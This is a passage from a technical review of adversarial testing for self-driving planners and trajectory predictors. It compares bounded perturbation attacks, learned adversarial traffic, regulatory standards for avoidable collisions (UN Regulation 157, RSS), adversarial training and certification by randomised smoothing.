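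| Plan-R1 | 75.9 → 71.7 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 79.4 → 73.2 |
| Plan-R1 after training against AWM | 77.7 → 74.5 | 93.4 → 91.5 | 80.5 → 77.9 |

The attack was surprisingly mild. It lowered every planner's overall score, but two of the seven planners collided slightly less often than in normal traffic. The main effects were closer encounters and slower progress. The attackers were trained against Plan-R1, whose score fell the most, so some of what they learned is specific to that planner.

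Training Plan-R1 against these attackers raised its ordinary score on Test14-hard in replayed traffic from 77.5 to 80.1. Its score on InterPlan-LongTail, a set of rare and difficult interactions, rose from 34.9 to 40.7. PDM-Closed scores 45.9 on the same set without such training.

Nie and colleagues also compared AWM with their own versions of older attacks. Their version of KING, which uses gradients to search directly over how vehicles move, disrupted traffic more than AWM in its most aggressive form, but it drove less realistically and caused more crashes between other vehicles. Their versions of STRIVE and CAT stayed closer to normal traffic and did less damage in the worst scenes. Forcing two vehicles to attack in every scene could make the attack stronger, but also less realistic.

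### Jaywalkers and red lights

Testers can also write the dangerous behaviour themselves instead of searching for it. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, did this because the standard nuPlan benchmark, Val14, no longer separated the planners they wanted to compare. Their baselines all scored between 91% and 92%, and all build on PDM-Closed, which does unusually well on Val14. Learned planners still had room to improve; Plan-R1 scored 87.7 in reactive traffic in Nie and colleagues' comparison.

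Zhao and Soatto simulated pedestrians who step into the road and cars that run red lights, and varied the timing and acceleration. Some pedestrians run, and the ego vehicle has to slow down for them. Others walk slowly, and it should speed up slightly to pass before they reach its lane, because if it slows down it will arrive just as they do.

Their own planner simulates an adversary while driving. For each path it considers, a diffusion model generates two normal predictions of what others will do and eight guided toward a collision with the vehicle on that path. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest average cost. The table compares it with planners that use only normal predictions or assume that everyone keeps a constant velocity. The overall score includes additional jaywalking scenes with other vehicles present.

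| How the planner judges a path | Overall | Running pedestrian | Walking pedestrian | Red-light runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep a constant velocity | 66.2 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| Average of normal predictions | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100 | 79.2 |
| Average of the worst half | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100 | 87.2 |
| Single worst prediction | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 |
| Mix of normal and adversarial predictions | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100 | 87.2 |

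Planning for the single worst prediction works best against a running pedestrian but fails about half the time against a walking one. Planning only for adversarial predictions also hurts performance. When Zhao and Soatto removed the normal predictions from their planner, its score in the jaywalking scenes without other vehicles fell from 87.1 to 62.1, below the 79.6 it reached with normal predictions alone.

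Because the testers write these behaviours by hand, they can include acts to which a traffic model would assign almost no probability, and they can confirm that a good driver could cope with them. A score of 91.9 against running pedestrians shows that most of those collisions were avoidable. But the method covers only a few situations and doesn't search for the timing that would be worst for a particular planner.

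### Too strict or too loose

Ordinary traffic data contain few or no examples of hostile driving. The nuPlan data cover about 1,500 hours, or about 45,000 km at an average of 30 km/h. If drivers deliberately blocked a car once every 100,000 km on average, the data would have a 64% chance of containing no example. A model trained on such data would assign an extremely low probability to the patrol car's swerve that blocked a Waymo in California. A test that strictly limited how improbable the adversary's behavior could be would therefore exclude this swerve along with absurd maneuvers.

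Loosening the limit allows hostile driving again, but it also allows attacks that no driver could survive. Any planner will crash if cars close in on it from all sides, and its designers learn nothing from counting that crash as a failure. Collision rates in this literature are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report how many collisions were avoidable. Most don't, and regulators have had to develop their own standards for what a vehicle should be able to avoid.

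I think the learned model is most useful for the vehicles that aren't attacking, because it makes them brake and steer like ordinary drivers. STRIVE's weights already have roughly this effect. For the attacker, it seems easier to defend limiting acceleration and steering and checking that the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision than using a probability from a model trained without examples of attacks.

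The table compares the limits.

| Limit | Can a car drive it? | Does it allow new manoeuvres? | Does the adversary react? | Can real data set the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step bound on positions | Often not, without a vehicle model | Only small parts of them | Usually not | Yes for tracking errors; no for a driver, whose unperturbed path nobody can observe |
| Physical limits (AdvSim) | Yes, if tyre grip is included | Yes, if the human's path stays clear | No | Yes, from vehicle tests |
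| Learned traffic model (STRIVE) | Mostly | Yes | No, but the search allows for the planner's responses | Partly; the probability depends on the model |
| Hostile destination (IntSim) | Mostly; a learned model draws the final path | Yes | Yes | Partly, for acceleration and jerk |
| Guided diffusion | Mostly | Yes, those the tester chooses | Yes | Partly, for speed, acceleration and jerk |
| At most two attackers (AWM) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | In principle, from incident reports |

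## Which collisions a vehicle is expected to avoid

A driver who wants to hit an automated vehicle can ram it while it waits at a red light, and no planner can prevent that. Rempe and colleagues exclude such scenes from STRIVE's search by dropping any in which the ego vehicle would never move faster than 1 m/s, because it would be a "sitting duck".

A moving vehicle may also be unable to avoid a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by others on a busy road. Whatever it does, one of the others could still drive into it, and it could avoid ever being in that position only by staying in the parking lot. A realistic test therefore has to state which collisions the ego vehicle is expected to avoid, as well as what the adversarial vehicle may do. The per-step bound limits only the adversarial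 vehicle.

### Cut-ins under UN Regulation 157

Regulators needed such a standard before they could approve automated vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. An active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another.

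For cut-ins, the regulation gives numbers. It measures the gap at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The ego vehicle must avoid a collision if the other car is slower and keeps its speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

v_rel is the difference in speed, and the time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by v_rel. The formula describes a vehicle that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The table gives the smallest gaps the vehicle has to handle.

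| Ego vehicle | Car cutting in | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 20 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 130 km/h | 80 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |

Suppose a recorded car stays in the middle of its lane, with 1 m between its side and the line. It must move about 1.3 m sideways before its wheel is 0.3 m past the marking, the point at which the gap is measured under the regulation. A 1 m bound stops the car at the line, and a completed cut-in ends 3.7 m from the recorded position, so no permitted perturbation of this recording is a cut-in of the kind the regulation describes. Adjusting ε for a wider or narrower lane doesn't help, because a bound derived from the distance to the line always stops the car there.

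The ego vehicle must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless a cut-in has shortened the normal following distance. At 60 km/h, that distance is at least 26.7 m. A 1 m bound on the perturbation excludes such a stop unless the recorded trajectory already contains one.

If the recording already contains a cut-in, a perturbation of 1 m can change whether the regulation requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the formula requires this for a 5 m gap but not if the perturbation shortens the gap to 4 m. A bounded test can therefore produce a crash that the cut-in rule would excuse, even though the adversarial vehicle makes the same manoeuvre as in the recording.

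Neither rule covers a driver who cuts in close and then brakes. The cut-in rule assumes that the other car keeps its speed, and the braking rule excludes gaps that a cut-in has shortened. Pal and colleagues simulated this combination, and a fraudster staging a collision might well use it. The regulation acknowledges that a system might not avoid every collision outside the listed conditions, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

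### The careful driver

The United Nations regulation offers two models of a competent and careful human driver to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions. If the model driver would have avoided a collision, the ego vehicle should avoid it too.

The first model driver reacts in fixed steps. A car normally wanders up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, so the driver suspects a cut-in only when the other car goes beyond that. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The driver sees a danger only if the time to collision is at most 2 seconds.

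In the first row of the table, the other car drifts sideways at 1 m/s. When it crosses the 0.375 m threshold, the model driver needs about 10 m to avoid a collision. By the time the wheel is 0.3 m past the marking, 4.8 m of that remains, close to the 4.5 m in the cut-in rule. If the car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s, the driver has less warning and needs a gap of 7.1 m at the same point. The rule still requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision at 4.5 m, so for fast cut-ins it requires more than the first model driver could do.

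The second model driver anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. This driver keeps braking within 4 m/s² where possible and 6 m/s² at most, and assumes the other car may brake at up to 7 m/s².

Neither model uses distance from a nominal trajectory, but the first can help to judge what happens within a 1 m bound, since its 0.375 m threshold is well inside that bound. An adversarial vehicle that weaves a metre to each side every four seconds spends about 1.5 seconds at a time beyond the threshold. The model driver starts braking after 1.15 seconds if the time to collision is short enough, so an ego vehicle that brakes briefly for such a weave may be driving as a careful person would.

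In the fake lane change that Zhang and colleagues computed, the vehicle brakes at 12 m/s², harder than the first model driver ever does (0.85 g, or 8.3 m/s²). Under the regulation, a vehicle may make an emergency manoeuvre only if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision. A bounded test would be more informative if it compared the ego vehicle's braking with a careful driver's instead of measuring prediction error alone, although regulators wrote the driver models to classify collisions, not false alarms.

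### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, ask who is to blame for a collision. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. Drivers must take reasonable care, which means preparing for the worst that others might reasonably do, but not for everything they could do, since that would make driving impossible.

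RSS starts from five rules:

- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't take the right of way unless others give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars driving in the same direction, the first rule becomes a minimum safe distance:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)}

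The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car may still accelerate at a during the response time ρ, then it brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

The paper argues that regulators should set the parameters, so the values here are only an illustration. Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance in metres is

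10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4.

If the rear car can also count on braking at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of only 12.8 m. If it has to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it needs 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a driver who assumed any car might stop instantly would treat them all as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow.

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once the response time is over. The paper proves by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used formal verification to examine this rule and the corresponding rule for cars driving toward each other.

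The proof doesn't depend on why the front car brakes, so an ego vehicle that follows RSS and starts at a safe distance avoids hitting it in a brake-check or an ordinary stop, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max. RSS limits how hard the other car may brake, while the per-step bound limits how far it may be from its nominal position.

When the ego vehicle travels at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h, the same illustrative parameters give an RSS safe distance of about 40 m, compared with 4.5 m in Regulation 157's cut-in rule. RSS allows for the other car braking hard after it moves over, whereas the cut-in rule assumes that it keeps its speed. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in 5 m ahead creates a dangerous situation and probably bears the blame for a crash, but the regulation still requires the ego vehicle to avoid that crash.

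The formula also applies to the false alarms that bounded attacks cause. If the ego vehicle brakes at 12 m/s² for a lane change that never happens, it exceeds the maximum braking rate that the driver behind is assumed to allow for. A driver who has left enough room for braking at 8 m/s² may then be too close to stop in time.

### Keeping only attacks with an escape

Researchers can also check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided each generated collision. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) observes that earlier search methods did not sort their scenarios by this criterion. It proposes a classification that does, and that also works on scenarios from other generators.

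*FREA* (2024) limits its attack using the ego vehicle's largest feasible region, roughly the set of situations from which some way of driving still avoids a crash. The adversary should push the ego vehicle close to the edge of this region but not out of it. The paper reports more near misses and significantly fewer unavoidable collisions.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) tests whether a collision is avoidable by simulating each candidate trajectory with an expert controller driving the ego vehicle. The researchers keep the trajectories that the expert survives, and from these choose the one most likely to hit the vehicle when the planner they are training drives it. The expert's survival shows that at least one driving program can avoid a collision, but a better controller might also avoid some attacks that defeat the expert.

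A simple formula can be far too generous. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

v² / (2 × 6.5 m/s²) + 1.5 m.

At 15 m/s, this distance is 18.8 m. Suppose the road ahead is empty until a car swerves in 3 m in front of the ego vehicle and brakes. A moment before the swerve, the clear distance was well over 18.8 m, so under a literal reading the collision was avoidable, even though the ego vehicle would have had to brake for a car that was still in the next lane. The formula also leaves out reaction time, and half a second would add 7.5 m at this speed. The paper calls its measure weak evidence that a planner has a correctable fault.

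*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) directly accounts for reaction time by requiring the ego vehicle to keep to its original driving, which the researchers fixed before adding the attack, until the reaction delay is over. The collision is avoidable if, from then on, the vehicle could have stayed on the road without touching anyone, apart from being struck from behind.

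The method finds this escape with full knowledge of what the attacker will do next. The researchers therefore also check whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use that knowledge, would have avoided the collision. Reporting both results shows how many escapes depend on foresight.

Researchers could apply the same checks to bounded attacks. The left-turn collision courses that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues found are a good candidate because the ego vehicle had only 1.2 seconds to respond. However, researchers would need to consider whether the exception for rear-end collisions should apply, since these are the main danger when a bounded attack makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily.

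### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards.

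The new rules depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) than on pass/fail criteria.

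A system still has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but a proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave it to manufacturers to explain how they determine that level of safety. They could use several approaches, and the guidance would not presume that any of them is better than the others. A GlobalAutoRegs entry on a British proposal of May 2026 names two, one based on a reference driver and one based on behaviour.

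A manufacturer could presumably include bounded-test results in its safety case, but it would then have to explain how shifts of up to a metre relate to the situations a careful driver handles. The lane-width argument doesn't establish that connection. The details may still change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments and the working group's December 2026 agenda includes how to assess the careful-driver standard.

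### Where a hostile driver belongs

Vehicle rules treat deliberate attacks separately from ordinary hazards. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work this involves. Both are about protecting a vehicle's electronics and the functions that depend on them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. Some guidance covers both subjects. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* is mainly about safety but also outlines cybersecurity considerations.

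Altering a camera feed or sending a false GPS signal is a cybersecurity threat, and a tracking error that no attacker caused is an ordinary hazard. Cardboard beside a parked car is harder to classify. Someone may have put it there to mislead the lidar, but nobody has tampered with the electronics, and boxes left out for collection could have the same effect.

A hostile driver fits neither category well. The ego vehicle's sensors may register the other car perfectly, and every component may work as intended, so cybersecurity engineers have no intrusion to block. Regulation 157's definition of operational safety comes closer, since it includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors by the driver, passengers and other road users". Hard braking by mistake clearly fits this wording. It is less clear whether a deliberate brake-check counts as misuse, and ramming doesn't fit well as either misuse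 or error.

Another driver's motive hardly matters when deciding which collisions the ego vehicle should avoid. The vehicle can't see why another car cuts in, and the regulation's formula gives the same result for a careless driver and a malicious one. Motive matters more when engineers estimate how often a hazard will occur. They may reasonably accept one that occurs once in a billion kilometres of ordinary traffic, but an attacker can repeat a manoeuvre that works. It therefore makes sense to judge hostile driving by the same standard of avoidability as any other driving, and not to discount it because it is rare in traffic data.

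## What a bounded attack shows about worst-case performance

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, describe bounded attacks as a common proxy for a model's worst-case performance in situations it has never seen. They train prediction models to resist attacks of up to 0.5 or 1 m, aiming to make the vehicle safer in uncertain situations generally. This can work only if a model's performance within the bound is a guide to its performance outside it.

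### Trajectories inside and outside the bound

In a given scene, a real adversary could drive smooth weaves, cut-ins and sudden stops. Of these, the per-step bound permits the weaves, but it also permits zigzags that no car could drive.

If the ego vehicle fails against a weave, which is in both B and S, a driver could cause that failure on a road. If it fails only against a zigzag at ten steps per second, no driver could cause the failure, although a tracking error might. Even if it handles everything in B, it may still fail against a cut-in or a sudden stop, because these are in S but not in B.

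Write W(A) for the worst-case performance over a set A, meaning the lowest safety score that the ego vehicle gets on any trajectory in A. Adding trajectories to a set can lower this score but never raise it. If B ∩ S stands for the trajectories that are in both sets, then

W(S) ≤ W(B ∩ S) ≤ lowest score that a search of B ∩ S finds.

Suppose a thorough search of drivable trajectories within 1 m of the original finds a lowest score of 0.8 out of 1. The search may have missed a worse trajectory within the bound, and a cut-in outside the bound may be worse still, so the true worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Researchers who report 0.8 as the worst case are giving the most favourable value their evidence allows. If the search also included trajectories no car could drive, the lowest score may come from one of those, and the true worst case could then be higher than that score.

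A formal certificate proves that the score never falls below some value anywhere in B. This removes the doubt about the search, but it doesn't cover the part of S outside B.

Testers can extend B by starting from more recordings. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that sort recordings by manoeuvre or by danger and test each group separately. However, covering even one manoeuvre takes many recordings. In a cut-in, for example, the gap might range from 5 to 45 m, and the other car might be 0 to 15 m/s slower than the ego vehicle. A perturbed car that starts with the recorded gap must stay within a third of a metre per second of the recorded speed to be within 1 m of the recorded position after three seconds. Covering every combination of gap and speed would therefore take at least 450 recordings,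 before varying when the car brakes.

Some prediction models also make it hard to search B properly. AgentFormer generates several possible futures from random numbers, which obscures the gradient that the search follows. Cao, Xu and colleagues therefore replace the random numbers with their most probable values during the attack. The prediction error then stops rising after about 20 rounds, which suggests that more rounds of the same search wouldn't help, though a different search might still find a larger error.

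### Two planners and a cut-in

Suppose two planners each drive at 20 m/s, with another car 8 m ahead in the next lane at the same speed. As long as that car stays within 1 m of its recorded path, neither planner collides or brakes, so both get a perfect score.

Now the other car moves over, still 8 m ahead, and brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². Both planners also brake at 6 m/s², but one starts after 0.3 seconds and the other after 1.0 second. Since both vehicles have the same initial speed and brake equally hard, the ego vehicle needs only the extra distance that it covers before it reacts:

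- 20 m/s × 0.3 s = 6 m, so the first planner stops with 2 m to spare.
- 20 m/s × 1.0 s = 20 m, so the second planner would need a gap of 20 m and has only 8 m.

The second planner hits the other car about 1.8 seconds after the braking starts, at a closing speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h). Any reaction time over 0.4 seconds leads to a collision, and the bounded test does not measure reaction time.

A bounded test can even rank the planners in the wrong order. If the other car drifts toward the line for half a second and then turns back, the quick planner may brake for 0.2 seconds while the slow one hasn't yet reacted. If the researchers count unnecessary braking as a failure, the slow planner scores better.

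A regulator might excuse the slow planner's crash because the first model driver in Regulation 157, who needs 1.15 seconds to start braking, would also crash if those 1.15 seconds began when the other car braked. An engineer choosing between the planners would still want to know that one of them avoids the collision.

### From prediction errors to collisions

Most bounded attacks target a prediction model, and a larger prediction error doesn't always change what the ego vehicle does. Cao, Xiao and colleagues evaluated AdvDO, the attack that perturbs a car's acceleration and steering, using both the ordinary average displacement error (ADE) and a version that gives more weight to road users whose positions strongly affect the ego vehicle's plan. The attack raised the ordinary ADE by 70% to 85%, but the weighted version by only 40% to 53%. Much of the extra error was therefore in predictions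 that mattered little to the planner.

They also connected the predictions to two planners. The rule-based planner, from STRIVE, keeps to the middle of its lane. The other, which uses model predictive control (MPC), samples possible paths and optimises the car's motion along them. Each plan in the open-loop test covered six seconds. In the closed-loop test, the ego vehicle replanned every half second, and the attack targeted six predictions in a row. The table gives the number of scenes out of 150.

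| Planner | Collisions, open-loop | Collisions, closed-loop | Left the road, open-loop | Left the road, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 | – | – |
| MPC | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

Replanning more than halved the rule-based planner's collisions, presumably because the vehicle could correct some of its mistakes. But 8% of the closed-loop scenes still ended in a collision, even though the trajectories were consistent with a vehicle model and the other car stayed within roughly a metre of its recorded trajectory.

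The table doesn't show how many of these collisions the attack caused, because Cao, Xiao and colleagues give no results for the same scenes without an attack. Rempe and colleagues found that the rule-based planner collided in 1.2% of their unmodified scenes, or about 2 in 150. If that rate applied here, the attack would account for about ten of the twelve collisions, but the two studies used different scenes and predictions. There is no similar figure for the MPC planner, but since it left the road in 23 scenes under attack, it probably sometimes does so in normal traffic too.

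*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) shows why collision rates under attack should be compared with a baseline. A planner that drives at constant velocity collided in 18.4% of the unmodified recordings and in 23.6% of scenes under an attack that isn't limited to small deviations. The rate of collisions that were the planner's own fault rose more, from 8.0% to 17.3%.

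Replay complicates the AdvDO results further. In one example, the attack makes the ego vehicle stop, and a replayed car hits it from behind.

### Training against bounded attacks

A bounded attack could still be useful for training even if it is a poor measure of the worst case. In adversarial training, the model repeatedly faces the most harmful perturbation that a search can find and learns to predict the recorded future anyway. Researchers write this as

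min over θ of max over δ in B of L(X + δ, Y),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, X for the observed past, Y for the recorded future and L for the error.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues trained AgentFormer against the original attack on positions by Zhang, Hu and colleagues and against AdvDO's attack on the controls. The miss rate in the table is the share of predictions whose end point is off by more than a set distance.

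| Training | Miss rate without attack | ADE, attack on positions | ADE, attack on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.2% | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| Against the attack on positions | 37.8% | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
| Against the attack on controls | 35.1% | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training against the attack on positions made the model worse at resisting that attack. Training against the attack on controls worked better, but it also slightly raised the error under the attack on positions and made the model noticeably less accurate in normal traffic.

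Cao, Xiao and colleagues suggest that unrealistic trajectories make poor training data, and about a tenth of the position attack's trajectories broke the curvature limit. The position attack was also the weaker of the two, and weak attacks make poor training data as well, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

RobustTraj, the training method of Cao, Xu and colleagues, suggests that the strength of the attack matters a lot. It trains on shifted positions without limiting speed or acceleration. Many of the resulting trajectories are unrealistic, but its search for adversarial trajectories is more effective. It also trains on unperturbed data, penalises the model if a perturbation changes its internal representation of the scene too much, and adds realistic extra trajectories. The table gives the ADE for AgentFormer, with a separately trained model for each bound. The last column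 uses the attack of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which limits speed and acceleration.

| Training | No attack | Positions, up to 0.5 m | Positions, up to 1 m | Up to 1 m, with limits on motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m | 3.34 m |
| Basic adversarial training | 2.52–2.56 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m | 3.52 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91–1.95 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m | 2.21 m |

With a bound of 0.5 m, RobustTraj cut the error under attack by 46% and raised the error in normal traffic by only 3%. In a smaller version of AgentFormer with a bound of 1 m, using the stronger attack in training cut the error under attack to 4.35 m, from 9.20 m with basic adversarial training. The other components lowered it to 3.82 m and restored most of the accuracy in normal traffic.

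As the last column shows, the limits on motion removed 78% of the error that the 1 m attack had added to the normally trained model. A weaker search probably explains part of this drop, but many of the excluded perturbations would have needed impossible motion. RobustTraj reduced the error by 67% under the unrestricted attack, but by only 34% under the restricted one, whose trajectories are more realistic.

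The AdvDO paper claims a 54% gain from adversarial training, but RobustTraj's 46% is the larger gain when both are measured the same way. The 54% matches the share of the *added* error that training removed (0.85 m of the 1.56 m added by the attack on controls), while the 46% is a share of the *total* error under attack. As a share of added error, RobustTraj's gain would be 73%, compared with AdvDO's 54%. As a share of total error, AdvDO's would be 25%, compared with RobustTraj's 46%.

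Cao, Xu and colleagues also tested RobustTraj in closed loop with an MPC planner, with perturbations bounded at 1 m. The normally trained model led to ten collisions under attack, and the robust model avoided all of them. They call this a 100% reduction, but with only ten cases, even a random sample would be consistent with the robust model failing in up to a quarter of such cases. If they looked only at scenes where the normal model had collided, they would also have missed any new collisions the robust model caused in other scenes.

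In semantics-guided training, Jiao and colleagues train one of the model's internal variables to represent the time gap to the car ahead, and others to represent whether the car is going straight, left or right. They report that this cuts errors under attack by 32% to 73%, although their figures for the attack on average error show a cut of only 26% on Apolloscape. In normal traffic, the average displacement error (ADE) rose by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2.

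They also tested whether training against one attack helps against another. The table gives the average error in metres on Argoverse 1, measured in the direction each attack targets.

| Trained against | Attack on average error | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.16 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Attack on average error | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Sideways attack | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
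| Forward attack | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

The gains from training against one type of attack carried over well to others. A model trained only against forward attacks resisted sideways attacks better than one trained against sideways attacks. But all three attacks stay inside B.

### Whether the gains carry over to cut-ins

No published study appears to have trained a model on bounded attacks and then tested it against cut-ins, hard braking or an adversary that exceeds the bound. There is some reason to expect such training could do harm.

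During the first second of a three-second cut-in, a car's trajectory can look like a bounded perturbation of a car that stays in its lane. Adversarial training teaches the model to predict that a car with such a trajectory will stay in its lane, as the recorded car did. RobustTraj also penalises the model for representing the two cars differently. A model trained this way might recognise a real cut-in later than one trained without perturbations, and in the two-planner example an extra tenth or two of a second decides whether the vehicle crashes.

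The training data also contain real lane changes with correct futures, so the model may learn to tell the difference. RobustTraj's 3% loss of accuracy in normal traffic seems to suggest that it does, but that figure is an average, and the loss could be much larger in lane changes. If lane changes made up 3% of the scenes and accounted for all of the loss, the error in those scenes would roughly double. Researchers could check this by reporting the error for lane changes separately.

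Related experiments show that a better score on adversarial data doesn't always mean fewer collisions. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares training data for two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, using closed-loop collision rates from the NeuroNCAP benchmark.

| Training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 37.5% |
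| Adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial scenes designed for each planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The scenes in the second row use the original human path as the correct answer, although that driver never faced the adversary. Training on them gave DiffusionDrive the lowest collision rate in an open-loop adversarial test but did not improve its closed-loop performance. The study concludes that open-loop scores don't track closed-loop safety for these planners. Bounded training may have a similar weakness because it also keeps the original recording as the correct answer. However, a prediction model forecasts another car's path instead of planning its own, so the same result may not apply.

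*CriticalScenes* (2026) uses generated paths that avoid the collision as the correct answer. After training, the collision rate over three seconds on 20 dangerous scenes the planners hadn't trained on fell from 9.6% to 3.6% for the planner UniAD and from 10.8% to 7.7% for SparseDrive. But the distance between SparseDrive's plans and the reference path after three seconds rose from 1.97 to 2.39 m. Researchers who measured only this distance would have concluded that the training had made SparseDrive worse.

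In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), adapting a planner by optimising a reward raised its collision rate from 17.0% to 39.8% of tests across 42 scripted cut-ins. When the car ahead braked hard, every version of the planner collided in 48% to 67% of tests, which the paper attributes to the lack of emergency braking in the training data. None of these planners had trained on bounded attacks, so the results are a reason for caution about bounded training but not evidence against it.

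Training against whole manoeuvres looks more promising. After Nie and colleagues trained their planner against learned adversaries, it improved on rare interactions it hadn't trained on and reacted earlier in their example scenes.

### What a certificate guarantees

Exhaustive checks of a neural network are too slow for most prediction models, so researchers usually certify the models by randomised smoothing, which combines predictions from many noisy copies of the observed trajectory. A small perturbation can change the combined prediction only by a limited amount, because nearby inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies.

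In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a pedestrian's observed trajectory and take the median prediction, which limits how far a perturbation can move the predicted positions. If the noise has a standard deviation σ and the perturbation is no larger than R, each coordinate of the median prediction stays between two percentiles of the noisy predictions, Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When R and σ are both 10 cm, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The method estimates them from 100 noisy copies of the trajectory in less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

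The size R is not a per-step bound. It limits the square root of the sum of all the squared shifts:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) ≤ R.

In their experiments, R is 0.1 m and the history has nine positions. One position can therefore move 10 cm if the others stay put, or all nine can move 3.3 cm each. R would have to be 3 m, thirty times as large, to cover a per-step bound of 1 m.

Even for these small perturbations, the guaranteed limits are loose. The final displacement error (FDE) of the three smoothed models was 1.14 to 1.23 m without a perturbation, but the certificate could rule out only errors above about 2 m. The predicted path collided with another pedestrian in 9% to 11% of scenes, while the area that the perturbed prediction might reach contained another pedestrian in 49% to 57%. A planner that avoided the whole area would probably stop for people it could safely have passed.

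Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, instead ask how large a perturbation can be before the prediction becomes unsafe. They call a prediction safe if its error is below a threshold, for example an ADE of 2 m. If at least a share p of the noisy copies gives a safe prediction, with p above one half, the certified size is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For any perturbation up to that size, at least half of the noisy copies still give a safe prediction. Because p is estimated from a sample, this holds only at a chosen confidence level, which was 99.9% in the experiments.

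The settings of the test also limit R. With σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 noisy copies, the formula can't give more than about 0.74 m, even if every copy is safe. On one example, R for Trajectron++ was 0.73 m at all four thresholds from 2 to 5 m, so that figure reflects σ and the number of copies more than the model. Spread evenly over the eight observed positions, 0.73 m comes to 26 cm each.

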